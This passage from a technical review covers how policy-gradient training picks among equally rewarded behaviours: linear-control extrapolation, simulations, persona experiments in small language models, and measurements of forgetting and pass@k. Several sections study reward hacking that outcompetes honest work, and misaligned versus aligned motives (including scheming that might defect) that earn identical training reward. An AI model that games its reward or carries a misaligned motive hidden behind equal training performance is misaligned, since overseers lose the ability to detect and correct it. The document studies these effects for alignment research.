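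Shang and colleagues tested a practical consequence on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each prompt contained two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the strict reward led it to learn both. When the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the strict reward failed. The experiment supports the idea that middling outputs can attract a policy, but it doesn't test the part of the explanation that involves feature overlap, which wasn't measured.

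Predicting which errors matter for a real reward model is harder. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure so that it doesn't penalise misranked outputs that score below the policy's average, then compared it with the results of training four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than the original, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

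### Few training starts leave many optimal controllers

Sharing parameters between states raises a different question about how the agent behaves from starting states that training did not cover. Razin and colleagues' 2024 paper on linear control gives the most precise answer in this section, and they believe it is the first analysis of how policy gradient's implicit bias affects behaviour from such states.

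Their setting is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory. The state x and the control u are lists of numbers, and the next state is Ax + Bu for fixed matrices A and B. A run of H steps costs

Σ xᵀQx + uᵀRu

where Q and R are fixed matrices. The first term usually penalises distance from zero and the second penalises effort. Minimising cost is the same as maximising reward. The policy, which control theorists call a controller, is a matrix K that sets u = Kx. It involves no randomness, and training computes the gradient of the cost exactly.

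Razin and colleagues set the control penalty R to zero and Q to the identity matrix, and allow the control to push the state in any direction. A controller is then optimal on the training starts exactly when it sends each of them to zero in one step, meaning (A + BK)x = 0 for each start x. If the starts do not span the state space, this condition leaves K undetermined in the remaining directions. With a five-dimensional state and one training start, 20 of K's 25 degrees of freedom are undetermined.

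The ties between optimal controllers depend on the objective not penalising control effort. Razin and colleagues note that such a penalty can leave only one optimal controller, even when training uses few initial states.

One measure of extrapolation uses the directions perpendicular to all the training starts. It averages the squared length of (A + BK)x over unit vectors x in these directions, which is zero if the controller responds perfectly. It then divides this average by that of a reference controller, which is optimal on the training starts and does nothing in the perpendicular directions. A value of 1 means no extrapolation and 0 means perfect extrapolation. A second measure uses the extra cost of whole runs from those directions instead of the error after one step.

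### Systems that do and do not visit new directions

Each gradient step changes K only along states that the system visited under the current controller. If a direction is perpendicular to every state visited during training, the controller's response to it never changes. Razin and colleagues start training from K = 0, so this response stays at zero.

Suppose first that A and B are the identity matrix, so the state stays where it is without control. From a training start of (1, 0), every later state lies on the first axis throughout training. The controller therefore learns to send (1, 0) to zero, but training doesn't change its response to (0, 1). A run that starts at (0, 1) stays there, adding H to the cost. With this system, the same happens for any set of training starts that doesn't span the space.

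Now suppose that A swaps the two coordinates. An untrained controller lets the state move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back, so training visits both axes. Let p be the length of the next state after (1, 0), and q the length of the next state after (0, 1). Both start at 1. For H = 2, the training cost is

1 + p² + p²q²

Any controller with p = 0 is optimal, whatever the value of q. But the gradient with respect to q is 2p²q, which is positive until p reaches zero. Training therefore improves the controller's response to (0, 1) only while the controller still makes mistakes from (1, 0). In the two-branch example for the natural gradient, early mistakes also determined how training divided probability between equally good actions.

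With a step size of 1/4, a single update sets p to 0 and q to 0.5, so the extrapolation measure is 0.25. With infinitely small steps, q ends at about 0.753 and the measure is 0.57. With a longer horizon, trajectories visit the second axis more often, which improves extrapolation in both cases.

| Horizon H | One large step | Infinitely small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

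Razin and colleagues prove the large-step result for any number of dimensions D. Their system moves the state through all D axes in turn, and H is a multiple of D. With a particular step size, one update reaches an optimal controller whose extrapolation measure is at most

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

For D = 5, the formula for the controller gives a measure that falls from 0.30 at H = 5 to 0.015 at H = 40. Extrapolation becomes perfect as H grows without limit. The small-step figures above show that the theorem's step size contributes a good deal to this result.

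This theorem also shows that the minimum-length rule for linear regression does not carry over to control, because the shortest optimal controller is the reference controller, which does not extrapolate. In the swap example with H = 2 and one large step, policy gradient produces a controller with a squared length of 1.25, compared with 1 for the reference controller. Regression updates stay within the span of the training inputs, whereas in control the agent's own movement adds further inputs to learn from.

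### Typical linear systems

The identity and the cyclic shift are extreme cases. For a more typical one, Razin and colleagues draw each entry of A independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D. From any non-zero initial state, a long enough run of such a system without control almost surely visits states that span the whole space.

They prove that a single small update improves extrapolation on average. After that update, the average measure divided by the reference controller's average is at most

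1 − ηH(H − 1)/D

However, the theorem requires the step size η to be extremely small, at most 1/(4DH(H − 1)M), where M is the product of the odd numbers up to 4H − 1. With D = 5, the guaranteed improvement is then about 0.01% for H = 2 and about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for H = 5. A second version holds with high probability for a single random system, but 90% confidence at H = 2 requires more than 12,600 dimensions.

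The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the effect but almost nothing about its size. It also covers only the first update, and measures the error after one step rather than the cost of a whole run.

Experiments fill some of this gap. Razin and colleagues trained controllers with D = 5 and H = 5 for 100,000 updates, repeating each setting with 20 random seeds. The controllers did not extrapolate in the identity system, and extrapolated substantially but imperfectly in the shift and random systems. Increasing H to 8 improved extrapolation, though training became unstable at much longer horizons. The theory does not explain two of their findings. Extrapolation was often worse in random systems than in the shift system, and it improved considerably when B and Q were random as well as A.

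### Pendulums and quadcopters

Razin and colleagues then replaced the linear controller with a four-layer neural network and the linear system with a simulated pendulum. The task was to bring the pendulum upright, at an angle of 3.14 radians, and keep it there. They trained the network from two starts, at 2.64 and 3.64, and tested it from five others, including one with the pendulum hanging straight down at an angle of 0. In all five tests, the pendulum finished between 3.10 and 3.18.

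An untrained network applies almost no force, so early in training the pendulum falls from its starting position and passes through lower ones. This fits the explanation from linear systems, although nobody has proved a theorem for this case.

The researchers also trained a network to do well from the two training starts and badly from the test starts. It finished at 3.14 and 3.15 from the training starts, but left the pendulum hanging down from all five test starts. Success from the training starts therefore did not force the earlier result, though this experiment does not show how often ordinary training would find such a controller.

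The second system was a simulated quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, whose state has 12 numbers. Its target was a height of 1 metre. Training used seven starts at heights from 0.75 to 1.25 metres, and the tests used five starts at 0.5 metres:

| Horizontal position at start | Final height |
|---|---|
| Directly below the target | 1.00 |
| 0.25 along the first axis | 1.02 |
| 0.25 along the second axis | 1.04 |
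| −0.25 along the first axis | 0.50 |
| −0.25 along the second axis | 0.88 |

Razin and colleagues describe the extrapolation in both systems as near-perfect, judging by cost relative to the deliberately bad controller. But the quadcopter clearly failed from one of the five starts, ending at 0.50 metres, tilted by about 40 degrees and falling at 3.2 metres per second. It succeeded from the mirror-image start. Since the training starts were symmetrical, the difference probably comes from the network's random starting weights, which would make it another case of the starting policy affecting behaviour that the reward does not determine.

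Performance also declined with distance from the training starts. In a separate run with additional tests from 0.25 metres, the quadcopter was still falling at 1.4 to 3.1 metres per second at the end of each of the five lowest runs.

In another test, a network trained from starts 0.5 metres to the side of the target also brought the quadcopter close to the target from 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25 metres to the side. Passing through those positions early in training cannot explain this result, because an uncontrolled quadcopter falls without drifting sideways. Razin and colleagues conclude that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration. Shared features in the network could carry a response from one side position to another, but the experiment did not measure them. The quadcopter runs also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates, so they don't isolate the bias of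 plain policy gradient.

### Robustness and products of matrices

Implicit bias can also affect the path of training when there is only one best controller. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which policy gradient keeps a controller's parameters within certain constraints throughout training. Zhang, Hu and Başar show that natural gradient and Gauss–Newton updates (which rescale the gradient using curvature) preserve a constraint on robustness to disturbances without a step that enforces it. A controller that starts robust stays robust, which matters if someone stops training early or runs the controller while it is still learning.

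Writing the controller as a product of matrices changes its behaviour in unvisited directions. Consider a state (x₁, x₂) in which x₂ never changes and the control u is added to x₁. Training starts from (1, 0), so it only visits states on the first axis. A linear controller sets u = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂. The gradient on k₂ is always zero, so k₂ keeps its starting value.

The same controller can also be written in two layers, as u = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Starting from a = 0.5, b₁ = −0.5 and b₂ = 0.5 gives k₁ = −0.25 and k₂ = 0.25. Training must bring k₁ = ab₁ to −1. With small steps, a² − b₁² stays constant, so a reaches 1 and b₁ reaches −1. The weight b₂ does not change, but k₂ = ab₂ doubles to 0.5 because a has doubled.

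From a start of (0, 1), the best value of k₂ is zero, because any other value pushes x₁ away from zero. The trained two-layer controller therefore settles at x₁ = 0.5, whereas a linear controller with the same starting policy would settle at 0.25. The two-layer controller's squared error is four times larger, even though both controllers are optimal on the training start. With a = −0.5, b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.5, the starting policy and the result are unchanged. But a = 1, b₁ = −0.25 and b₂ = 0.25 also give the same starting policy, and training then ends with k₂ at about 0.31, so, as with tied actions, the starting policy alone does not determine the result.

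### What linear control can tell us about large networks

The linear results separate two ways in which training can affect an unfamiliar situation. The agent may pass through similar states while it is still learning, or an update made elsewhere may change parameters that the unfamiliar situation also uses. Both can happen in a large network. The two-layer example shows that adding one layer can be enough to produce this second effect in situations where a linear controller's behaviour would not change.

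When a language model is trained on single prompts, its outputs generally don't affect which prompt comes next, so any change in its behaviour on an unseen prompt must come through shared parameters. An agent that uses tools over many steps is closer to the control setting, because its early mistakes take it into states that a competent agent would rarely see.

Razin and colleagues suggest training from initial states that lead the system through more varied states. This could be useful, but they did not develop or test a method for choosing those initial states. Shang and colleagues cite work from 2026 reporting that the mix of training data can determine whether policy gradient learns a task at all.

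The numerical predictions do not carry over to large networks. The theorems for linear control assume exact gradients, no penalty on control and a controller that initially does nothing, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning with many existing behaviours. Its gradient overlaps also change during training, so measuring them at the start may not predict the final policy. Razin and colleagues note that current reinforcement learning methods often extrapolate poorly to unseen starts. Their deliberately bad pendulum controller shows that a policy can perform well in training and still fail from unseen starts. This gap also makes goal misgeneralisation possible.

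## Experiments with planted behaviours that earn equal reward

The proofs for a single decision predict that plain softmax training amplifies whichever of two equally rewarded behaviours starts out more common. To test this, researchers need to know the starting mix, so they either simulate a small policy or plant behaviours in a language model by supervised training. Simulations confirm the prediction, but the language model experiments mostly involve behaviours that differ in reward. The few traits with nearly equal reward have tended to stay near their starting frequency.

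### Early luck between equal actions

Geodesic simulated a softmax policy with three actions, two of which earn the same reward while the third earns less. The tied actions could represent completing a coding task while feeling happy and completing it while feeling distressed, if the reward depends only on the code. With exact gradients, the tied action that starts out more likely comes to dominate, consistent with the proof.

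The experiments also include simulations with RLOO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of actions and compares each reward with the others in the group. It matches GRPO when training makes one update per group and does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the rewards are (1, 1, 0) and a group of four contains the first action twice and the others once each. The average reward is 0.75. With a step size of 1, the update raises the first action's logit by 0.125 and the second's by 0.0625. The first action gets twice the increase only because the group happened to contain it twice, and the next group is then more likely to contain it again.

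Twenty runs that started from the same even split between two good actions ended with very different mixes of them. The spread was narrower with larger groups and a lower learning rate. Geodesic changed both settings and the number of steps at the same time, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

### Honest work beside a hack that always succeeds

In the second simulation, the policy can attempt a task honestly, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, use a hack that always succeeds, or take a third action that earns nothing. The expected rewards are therefore 0.8, 1 and 0. If honest work and the hack start out equally likely, training moves towards the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns honest work first, but longer training still moves it to the hack because exact gradients eventually lead to the action with the highest expected reward.

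Solving the small-step equations for three starting policies shows how long this can take. Each policy fails 80% of the time at first.

| Honest at start | Hack at start | Highest honest share | Time when the hack overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 28% | Immediately |
| 15% | 5% | 85% | About 69 |
| 19% | 1% | 99.8% | About 4,240 |

Lowering the hack's starting probability from 5% to 1% makes the change take about 60 times as long. With the 1% start, the policy is honest more than 90% of the time by about t = 15, and someone who stopped training at t = 1,000 would see almost no hacking. But the hack still has an advantage of about 0.2 at that point, so its logit keeps rising slowly.

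Sampling makes the outcome less predictable. With a starting probability of 1%, the first group of eight contains a hack about 8% of the time. If the other seven attempts fail, the hack's logit rises by 0.109 times the step size, about 13 times more than with the exact gradient. Geodesic found that some starts led to honest work under exact gradients but to the hack in some sampled runs, and concluded that a favourable start matters even more when training uses samples.

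Training can also miss a rare action entirely. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports this for GRPO in an artificial world where an agent has to switch its approach after its own failures. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the new action. Below a threshold, training strengthened the old habit, and above it, the agent learned to switch and did so across different rules. The new action earned more reward than the old habit, so the result concerns whether training discovers a better action, not how it chooses between equally rewarded ones.

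Geodesic's simulation uses one set of probabilities for all tasks, so the policy cannot work honestly on the tasks it can solve and hack only the rest. A language model might learn to do this. On the tasks it can solve, honest work and the hack would then earn equal reward, and the starting mix of the two could have a lasting effect.

### Motives that differ only outside training

The third simulation replaces actions with what Geodesic call cognitive patterns, meaning motives or ways of thinking that lead to actions. One pattern usually fails the task. An aligned pattern and a misaligned pattern succeed equally often in training, but outside training the misaligned one usually fails. The policy is a softmax over the patterns, and each pattern's behaviour stays fixed.

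The aligned and misaligned patterns therefore behave like two actions with equal reward, and the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. Geodesic compared three runs with different starting mixes of the two patterns. Their success rates in training were indistinguishable, but only the run that started with more weight on the aligned pattern did well outside training.

For example, suppose both patterns succeed 90% of the time in training, but outside training the aligned pattern succeeds 90% of the time and the misaligned one only 10%. A policy with 80% of its weight on the aligned pattern then succeeds 74% of the time outside training, while a policy with the weights reversed succeeds 26% of the time. Both policies succeed 90% of the time in training, so they can't be distinguished by their training reward.

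The prediction depends on the motives earning exactly equal reward. Geodesic note that a scheming motive might earn slightly less because it would sometimes lead the model to defect, so the honest motive could gain weight even if it started with little. They also warn that their simulations do not prove that language models behave this way.

### Two personas in a language model

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model version of this set-up. They took multiple-choice science questions and put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each one. The questions under the two labels were identical. They then planted two personas in Gemma 3 1B, a small language model:

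- Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B.
- Bob answers correctly under label B and refuses under label A.

Each response began with the persona's name, so the researchers could see which persona was active. Supervised training used 375 questions, each with all four combinations of persona and label, for a total of 1,500 examples. After this training, each name appeared in about half of the model's responses.

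The researchers then ran GRPO on 480 questions with label A. The reward depended only on the answer, not on names. Over five random seeds, average accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0, and the model almost always answered as Alice under both labels. Training on label B instead selected Bob and reduced accuracy under label A to zero.

The model refused questions under label B because training had selected a persona that refuses under that label, not because it had lost its knowledge of science. After training, its accuracy under label A was close to the original Gemma model's 65%, and the questions under label B were no harder.

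If the model switches from choosing Alice half the time to choosing her every time, accuracy under label A should roughly double, but it rose by a factor of only 1.6. Testing at temperature zero affected the size of the gain, because the model then always produces its most likely next word. A slight preference for one name on a given question becomes a certainty, so the score no longer reflects an even mix. In preliminary tests at temperature 1, where the model samples according to its probabilities, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

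### Other models and less obvious labels

The pattern also appeared in other models. The figures are average accuracy over five runs, before and after reinforcement learning on label A.

| Starting model | Under label A | Under label B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |

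Refusing is an easy way to fail, so Barzdukas and colleagues also trained personas that gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.65 under label A and fell to 0.15 under label B. Accuracy under label B stayed above zero because the model sometimes got the question wrong, and the letter after a wrong answer can be the right one.

Another version had no labels. Alice answered science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34% and cut accuracy on science questions from 37% to zero. The effect therefore did not require an artificial label, although the model could still recognise the type of task from its content.

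The researchers also replaced the names with languages. A Gemma 4 model learned one policy that reasoned in English and answered only under label A, and another that reasoned in Chinese and answered only under label B. The researchers then rewarded correct answers under label B, with no reward for the language of the reasoning. Over three seeds, the share of Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% under label B and from 40% to 95% under label A. Accuracy rose from 38% to 87% under B and fell from 55% to 11% under A.

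These numbers allow a rough check of whether training changed only the mix. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered correctly 90% of the time when it reasoned in English under label A, and 88% of the time when it reasoned in Chinese under label B. If those rates stayed fixed, the final shares of each language would give an accuracy of 85% under B and about 5% under A. Measured accuracy was close to this under B, at 87%, and was 11% under A, with a standard deviation of 6 points. A change in the mix therefore accounts for most of the result, though small changes within each policy are possible.

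A larger version used six labels and twenty personas. Each persona answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the only persona that answered under all three, and accuracy on the remaining labels fell to zero.

### What the personas do not test

In all of these experiments, the winning persona earned more reward in training than its rivals. For example, on label A, Alice was often right while Bob earned nothing. The results therefore support the first part of the paper's proposition, that training suppresses policies with lower reward. The experiments do not test the second part, which concerns amplification among policies with equal reward.

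A small change to the version with twenty personas would provide that test. Ten of the personas answer under label A, so training on that label alone would leave them nearly tied. Researchers could give one of the ten a larger starting share and see whether its lead grew.

The proposition also assumes that the component policies stay fixed and that training changes only the weight on each one. In a language model, every update can change the policies too. Barzdukas and colleagues chose behaviours that the model could keep separate and named them in its output, which probably made the assumption more accurate than it would be for traits that arise in ordinary training. They found it difficult to remove the artificial labels, the explicit names and the simple question set together.

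### Traits that the reward does not measure

Geodesic proposed a more direct experiment. Researchers would use supervised training to give a model a harmless habit, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, and vary how often the habit appears before reinforcement learning. If amplification occurs, a habit that starts in 70% of outputs should become more common, and one that starts in 30% should become rarer.

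The simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) comes closest to this design. For each of 512 prompts, the policy chooses among 16 actions that are equally likely at the start. A hidden quality score determines how often an action earns reward. The researchers varied how many actions had an unrewarded trait and how strongly that trait correlated with quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it correlated positively with quality and declined when it correlated negatively.

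This simulation varies how common the trait is, but does not start any single action with a higher probability than the others. Softmax amplification applies to whatever has its own logit, so the two kinds of advantage can have different effects. For example, a policy might have four equally good actions and one bad one, each with a probability of 0.2, with three of the good actions sharing a trait. If each action has its own logit, exact gradients keep the good actions equally likely, so the trait ends at 75% of the policy, the same as its initial share of the good actions. But if one logit controls all the good actions with the trait and another controls the good action without it, the policy starts at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the trait's share tends to 100%. Whether a common trait becomes more common therefore depends on how the model represents it, and can't be predicted from its starting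 frequency alone.

Soubki and colleagues track traits with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let T be the average level of a trait, s the amount of the trait in an output, and ω the output's new probability divided by its old one. If an output's trait score does not change during training, then

change in T = Cov(ω, s)

This follows from the definition of an average, because ω averages to 1. The equation describes a change after the update has happened, and the researchers say it cannot forecast future training. Reward is also not a term in the equation. If training amplified one of two behaviours with equal reward, that behaviour would still have a positive covariance with ω.

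Soubki and colleagues used the equation to study how a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model responded to hints in four-option arithmetic questions. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and some runs had no hints. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Changing the hint barely affected the other models.

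The reward did not directly depend on agreement with the hint, but when hints were right half the time, a model that followed them would score twice as well as one that guessed. Training in those runs therefore selected a useful shortcut. When hints were right 25% of the time, following them earned the same as guessing and did not become more common. Solving the problem earned more than either, so even here the best behaviours were not exactly tied.

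A second test tracked internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model during 20 updates on school maths problems. Features that initially correlated positively with reward usually became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Five control features with almost no initial correlation stayed near their starting levels overall, though some moved for a while. Twenty updates may be too few to reveal slow amplification, and the experiment did not vary how common the features were at the start.

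Evidence from larger training runs also suggests that neutral traits tend to persist. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator equation to predict the course of reinforcement learning from each behaviour's frequency after supervised training and its reward advantage. In this equation, a behaviour with no advantage stays "frozen" at its starting frequency. The same holds for tied actions under the natural gradient, whereas plain softmax amplifies whichever tied action is already most likely. With a constant fitted to one run, the equation predicted whether misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Those tests involve behaviours with a reward advantage or disadvantage, so they are weaker evidence about exact ties.

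*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on a model that supervised training had taught to reason in Greek. Reinforcement learning with no reward for language barely changed the share of Greek reasoning, from 98.0% to 98.2%. The same training cut answer-format failures from 24.1% to 2.5%, so the model was learning. But a trait that starts at 98% has almost no room to grow, so the result cannot show whether reinforcement learning amplifies the trait or only preserves it.

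Large changes have appeared when a trait affected success. *PRIOR* (2026) compares three models that differed in how many tool calls their supervised examples contained. After the same reinforcement learning, all three reached about 66% to 68% accuracy with tools available, but their use of tools differed sharply:

| Supervised examples | Effect of tools on accuracy before RL | How often the model used tools, before and after RL |
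|---|---|---|
| Few tool calls | −0.3 points | 68% → 75% |
| Medium | −14.7 points | 59% → 21% |
| Many | −20.1 points | 51% → 5% |

The two models that were less accurate with tools largely stopped using them. The model that made few calls per question did about equally well using tools and answering directly, and it used tools slightly more after training. Amplification predicts an increase, since the model already used tools more often than not, but a small reward advantage for tools that emerged during training could also have caused it.

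Random rewards create a different kind of tie, because every output has the same expected reward. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths models with random rewards and found that RLOO and a related method, REBEL, left performance unchanged. They attribute the unexpected changes that other methods produce to clipping and normalisation in PPO and GRPO, which can bias the gradient estimate. An experiment on amplification with GRPO would therefore need to control for these effects, because a drift in a neutral trait might otherwise come from the biased estimate and not from the softmax.

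The practical question is whether developers can give a model good traits that last through later training, as Geodesic Research aims to do. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a discouraging early result. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before its later training. The documents affected behaviour in tests that resembled them. In agentic tests, the models were indistinguishable from one that had not seen the documents, and further reinforcement learning had a larger effect. The result is compatible with the theory of ties, because the experiment did not ensure that aligned and misaligned behaviour earned equal reward.

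### An update that stops reinforcing known rewards

If training amplifies a behaviour because it can keep reinforcing that behaviour indefinitely, one response is to limit the total reinforcement. Turner and Einhorn propose action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE) in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. ACTDE replaces the usual baseline, the estimated value of the situation, with the estimated value of the action the agent took. Once the estimate for that action is accurate, further samples of it cause no update.

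Their example has two actions, "wedding" with a reward of 1 and "party" with a reward of 0.5. The policy starts at 50% each, all value estimates start at zero, and each new reward replaces the old estimate. Suppose the agent draws wedding, party, party and then wedding again:

| Draw | Probability of wedding, standard advantage | Probability of wedding, ACTDE |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 73% | 73% |
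| Party | 82% | 62% |
| Party | 82% | 62% |
| Wedding | 88% | 62% |

With the standard estimate, each party lowers the estimated value of the situation, so the next wedding again looks better than expected, and the wedding's logit can rise without limit. With ACTDE, each action's logit rises by its reward once and then stops.

In this simple setting, ACTDE gives each action a final probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward). Actions with equal reward therefore keep their starting ratio, and chance differences in early sampling have no lasting effect as long as the agent tries every action. From the starting policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with rewards (1, 1, 0), ACTDE ends at about (0.57, 0.34, 0.08), which is also the best policy under a KL penalty of strength 1. However, the bad action keeps a probability of 8%, whereas the other methods would remove it.

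One reader of the proposal objected to this with the example of a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a co-worker. If both actions started out equally likely, ACTDE would still choose the harmful one about once in 24,000 decisions. In reply to a similar objection, Turner said that reward should shape how a model makes decisions and need not indicate what is best, so endless reinforcement is unnecessary.

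Another reader blamed the constant learning rate of the value estimate, not the definition of advantage. Decaying that rate would stop the estimate from swinging back and forth, but the proofs for exact gradients show that this would not prevent collapse.

Einhorn tested ACTDE on a three-layer transformer that played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which PPO learned immediately. With ACTDE, the model first alternated with high probability and then drifted towards a mixed strategy, but the results were inconsistent over ten trials. The drift may have been towards the predicted softmax policy, but the researchers thought a uniform policy more likely, which would mean the model was losing what it had learned. The results were also sensitive to implementation details.

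They hoped to compare the methods on pretrained language models in a text adventure, but the models did not learn to play it. ACTDE therefore has a clear theoretical effect in a small table of actions but has not been tested successfully on a language model. Turner also came to think that reinforcement learning from human feedback contributed less to language models' loss of variety than he had believed when he wrote the proposal.

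## Measurements of what reinforcement learning does to language model outputs

In the experiments with planted behaviours, researchers chose the starting mix. Ordinary training starts from whatever mix pretraining and fine-tuning produced. It often rewards only answers that a program can check, such as the final number in a maths problem. Many different outputs then earn full reward. Researchers have measured how far such training moves a model from its starting policy, and how many problems the model can still solve when it gets hundreds of attempts at each.

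### Distance from the starting policy

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting by testing the language models on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

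Training settings affect both learning and forgetting, so the study trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the two. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised training reached similar accuracy but lost much more of the old ability, with the largest loss in maths.

The KL divergence between the starting and trained policies, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting under both methods. In the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning reached a given accuracy with a smaller divergence, which would explain why it caused less forgetting.

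Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the comparison on a task small enough to train to convergence. A three-layer network was given images of handwritten digits and had to output any digit with the same parity, so for an image of a 4, every even digit was correct. They measured forgetting on a task the network had already learned, classifying pictures of clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%.

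### Sampling from the current policy

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two obvious ways. It trains on the model's own outputs, and it pushes down the bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry task by comparing four objectives:

| | Learns from correct outputs only | Also pushes down incorrect outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current outputs | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
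| Fixed outputs from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

The two objectives in the top row behaved alike, with less forgetting and a smaller KL divergence than the two in the bottom row. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy explains the difference. This contradicts concurrent work by Lai and colleagues, who attributed the reduced forgetting to learning from negative examples.

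The policy gradient formula predicts the similarity between GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce. Giving incorrect outputs a negative weight amounts to subtracting a baseline, which leaves the average update unchanged. The two methods therefore follow the same gradient on average, apart from GRPO's rescaling of rewards.

Fixed data can also work well if it resembles what the model would have produced. In the digit task, supervised learning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning produced a second network with the same trade-off as the first. Sampling from the current policy therefore seems to help because it keeps the training target close to the starting policy. Other ways of choosing a nearby target can also help.

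### Does training find the closest solution?

Shenfeld and colleagues go further and argue that policy gradient converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the initial policy. They start with rejection sampling, which draws outputs from a policy and keeps only the correct ones. Among distributions that produce only correct outputs, the distribution of the kept outputs is the closest to the original policy in KL divergence. For example, if a policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two are correct, the kept outputs have probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and 0. They then describe policy gradient as alternating between this filtering and fitting the policy to the kept outputs.

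Plain softmax training takes a small step towards the filtered outputs, without fitting them completely, and then samples again from the changed policy. The proofs for a single decision show that it ends at (1, 0, 0). The theorem's conclusion therefore cannot hold for the plain softmax gradient in general, although it holds for the natural gradient. The values below are for that example.

| Policy | KL divergence from the start |
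|---|---|
| Closest policy that is always correct | 0.22 |
| Plain softmax at t = 100 | 0.28 |
| Plain softmax in the limit | 0.69 |
| Supervised training on the second answer only | 1.20 |

Even in the limit, plain softmax stays closer to the starting policy than supervised training does when the labels happen to favour the less likely answer. The finding that reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting policy than supervised training is therefore compatible both with amplifying the most likely answer and with preserving the starting ratios.

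The digit task comes closer to testing the stronger claim. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the always-correct labelling with the smallest KL divergence from the starting network. A network trained on this labelling with supervised learning forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had already found the closest solution, the labelling should have given no advantage. Amplification among tied digits could explain the difference, but so could sampling noise or the network's shared weights.

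The law relating forgetting to divergence is also empirical. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on the new task damages old abilities, and they didn't test frontier models or methods that learn from slightly outdated samples.

### One attempt and many attempts

If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, it solves the problem at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of this probability over a set of problems. A high pass@k at large k means that the model can solve most of the problems at least occasionally.

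Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 6% and its pass@256 is above 99%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0.05%, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to about 56%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The models were from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and were tested on maths, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for the 32-billion-parameter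 base model than for its trained version.

Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition maths problems without a KL penalty. They tested the model on 821 other problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
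| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
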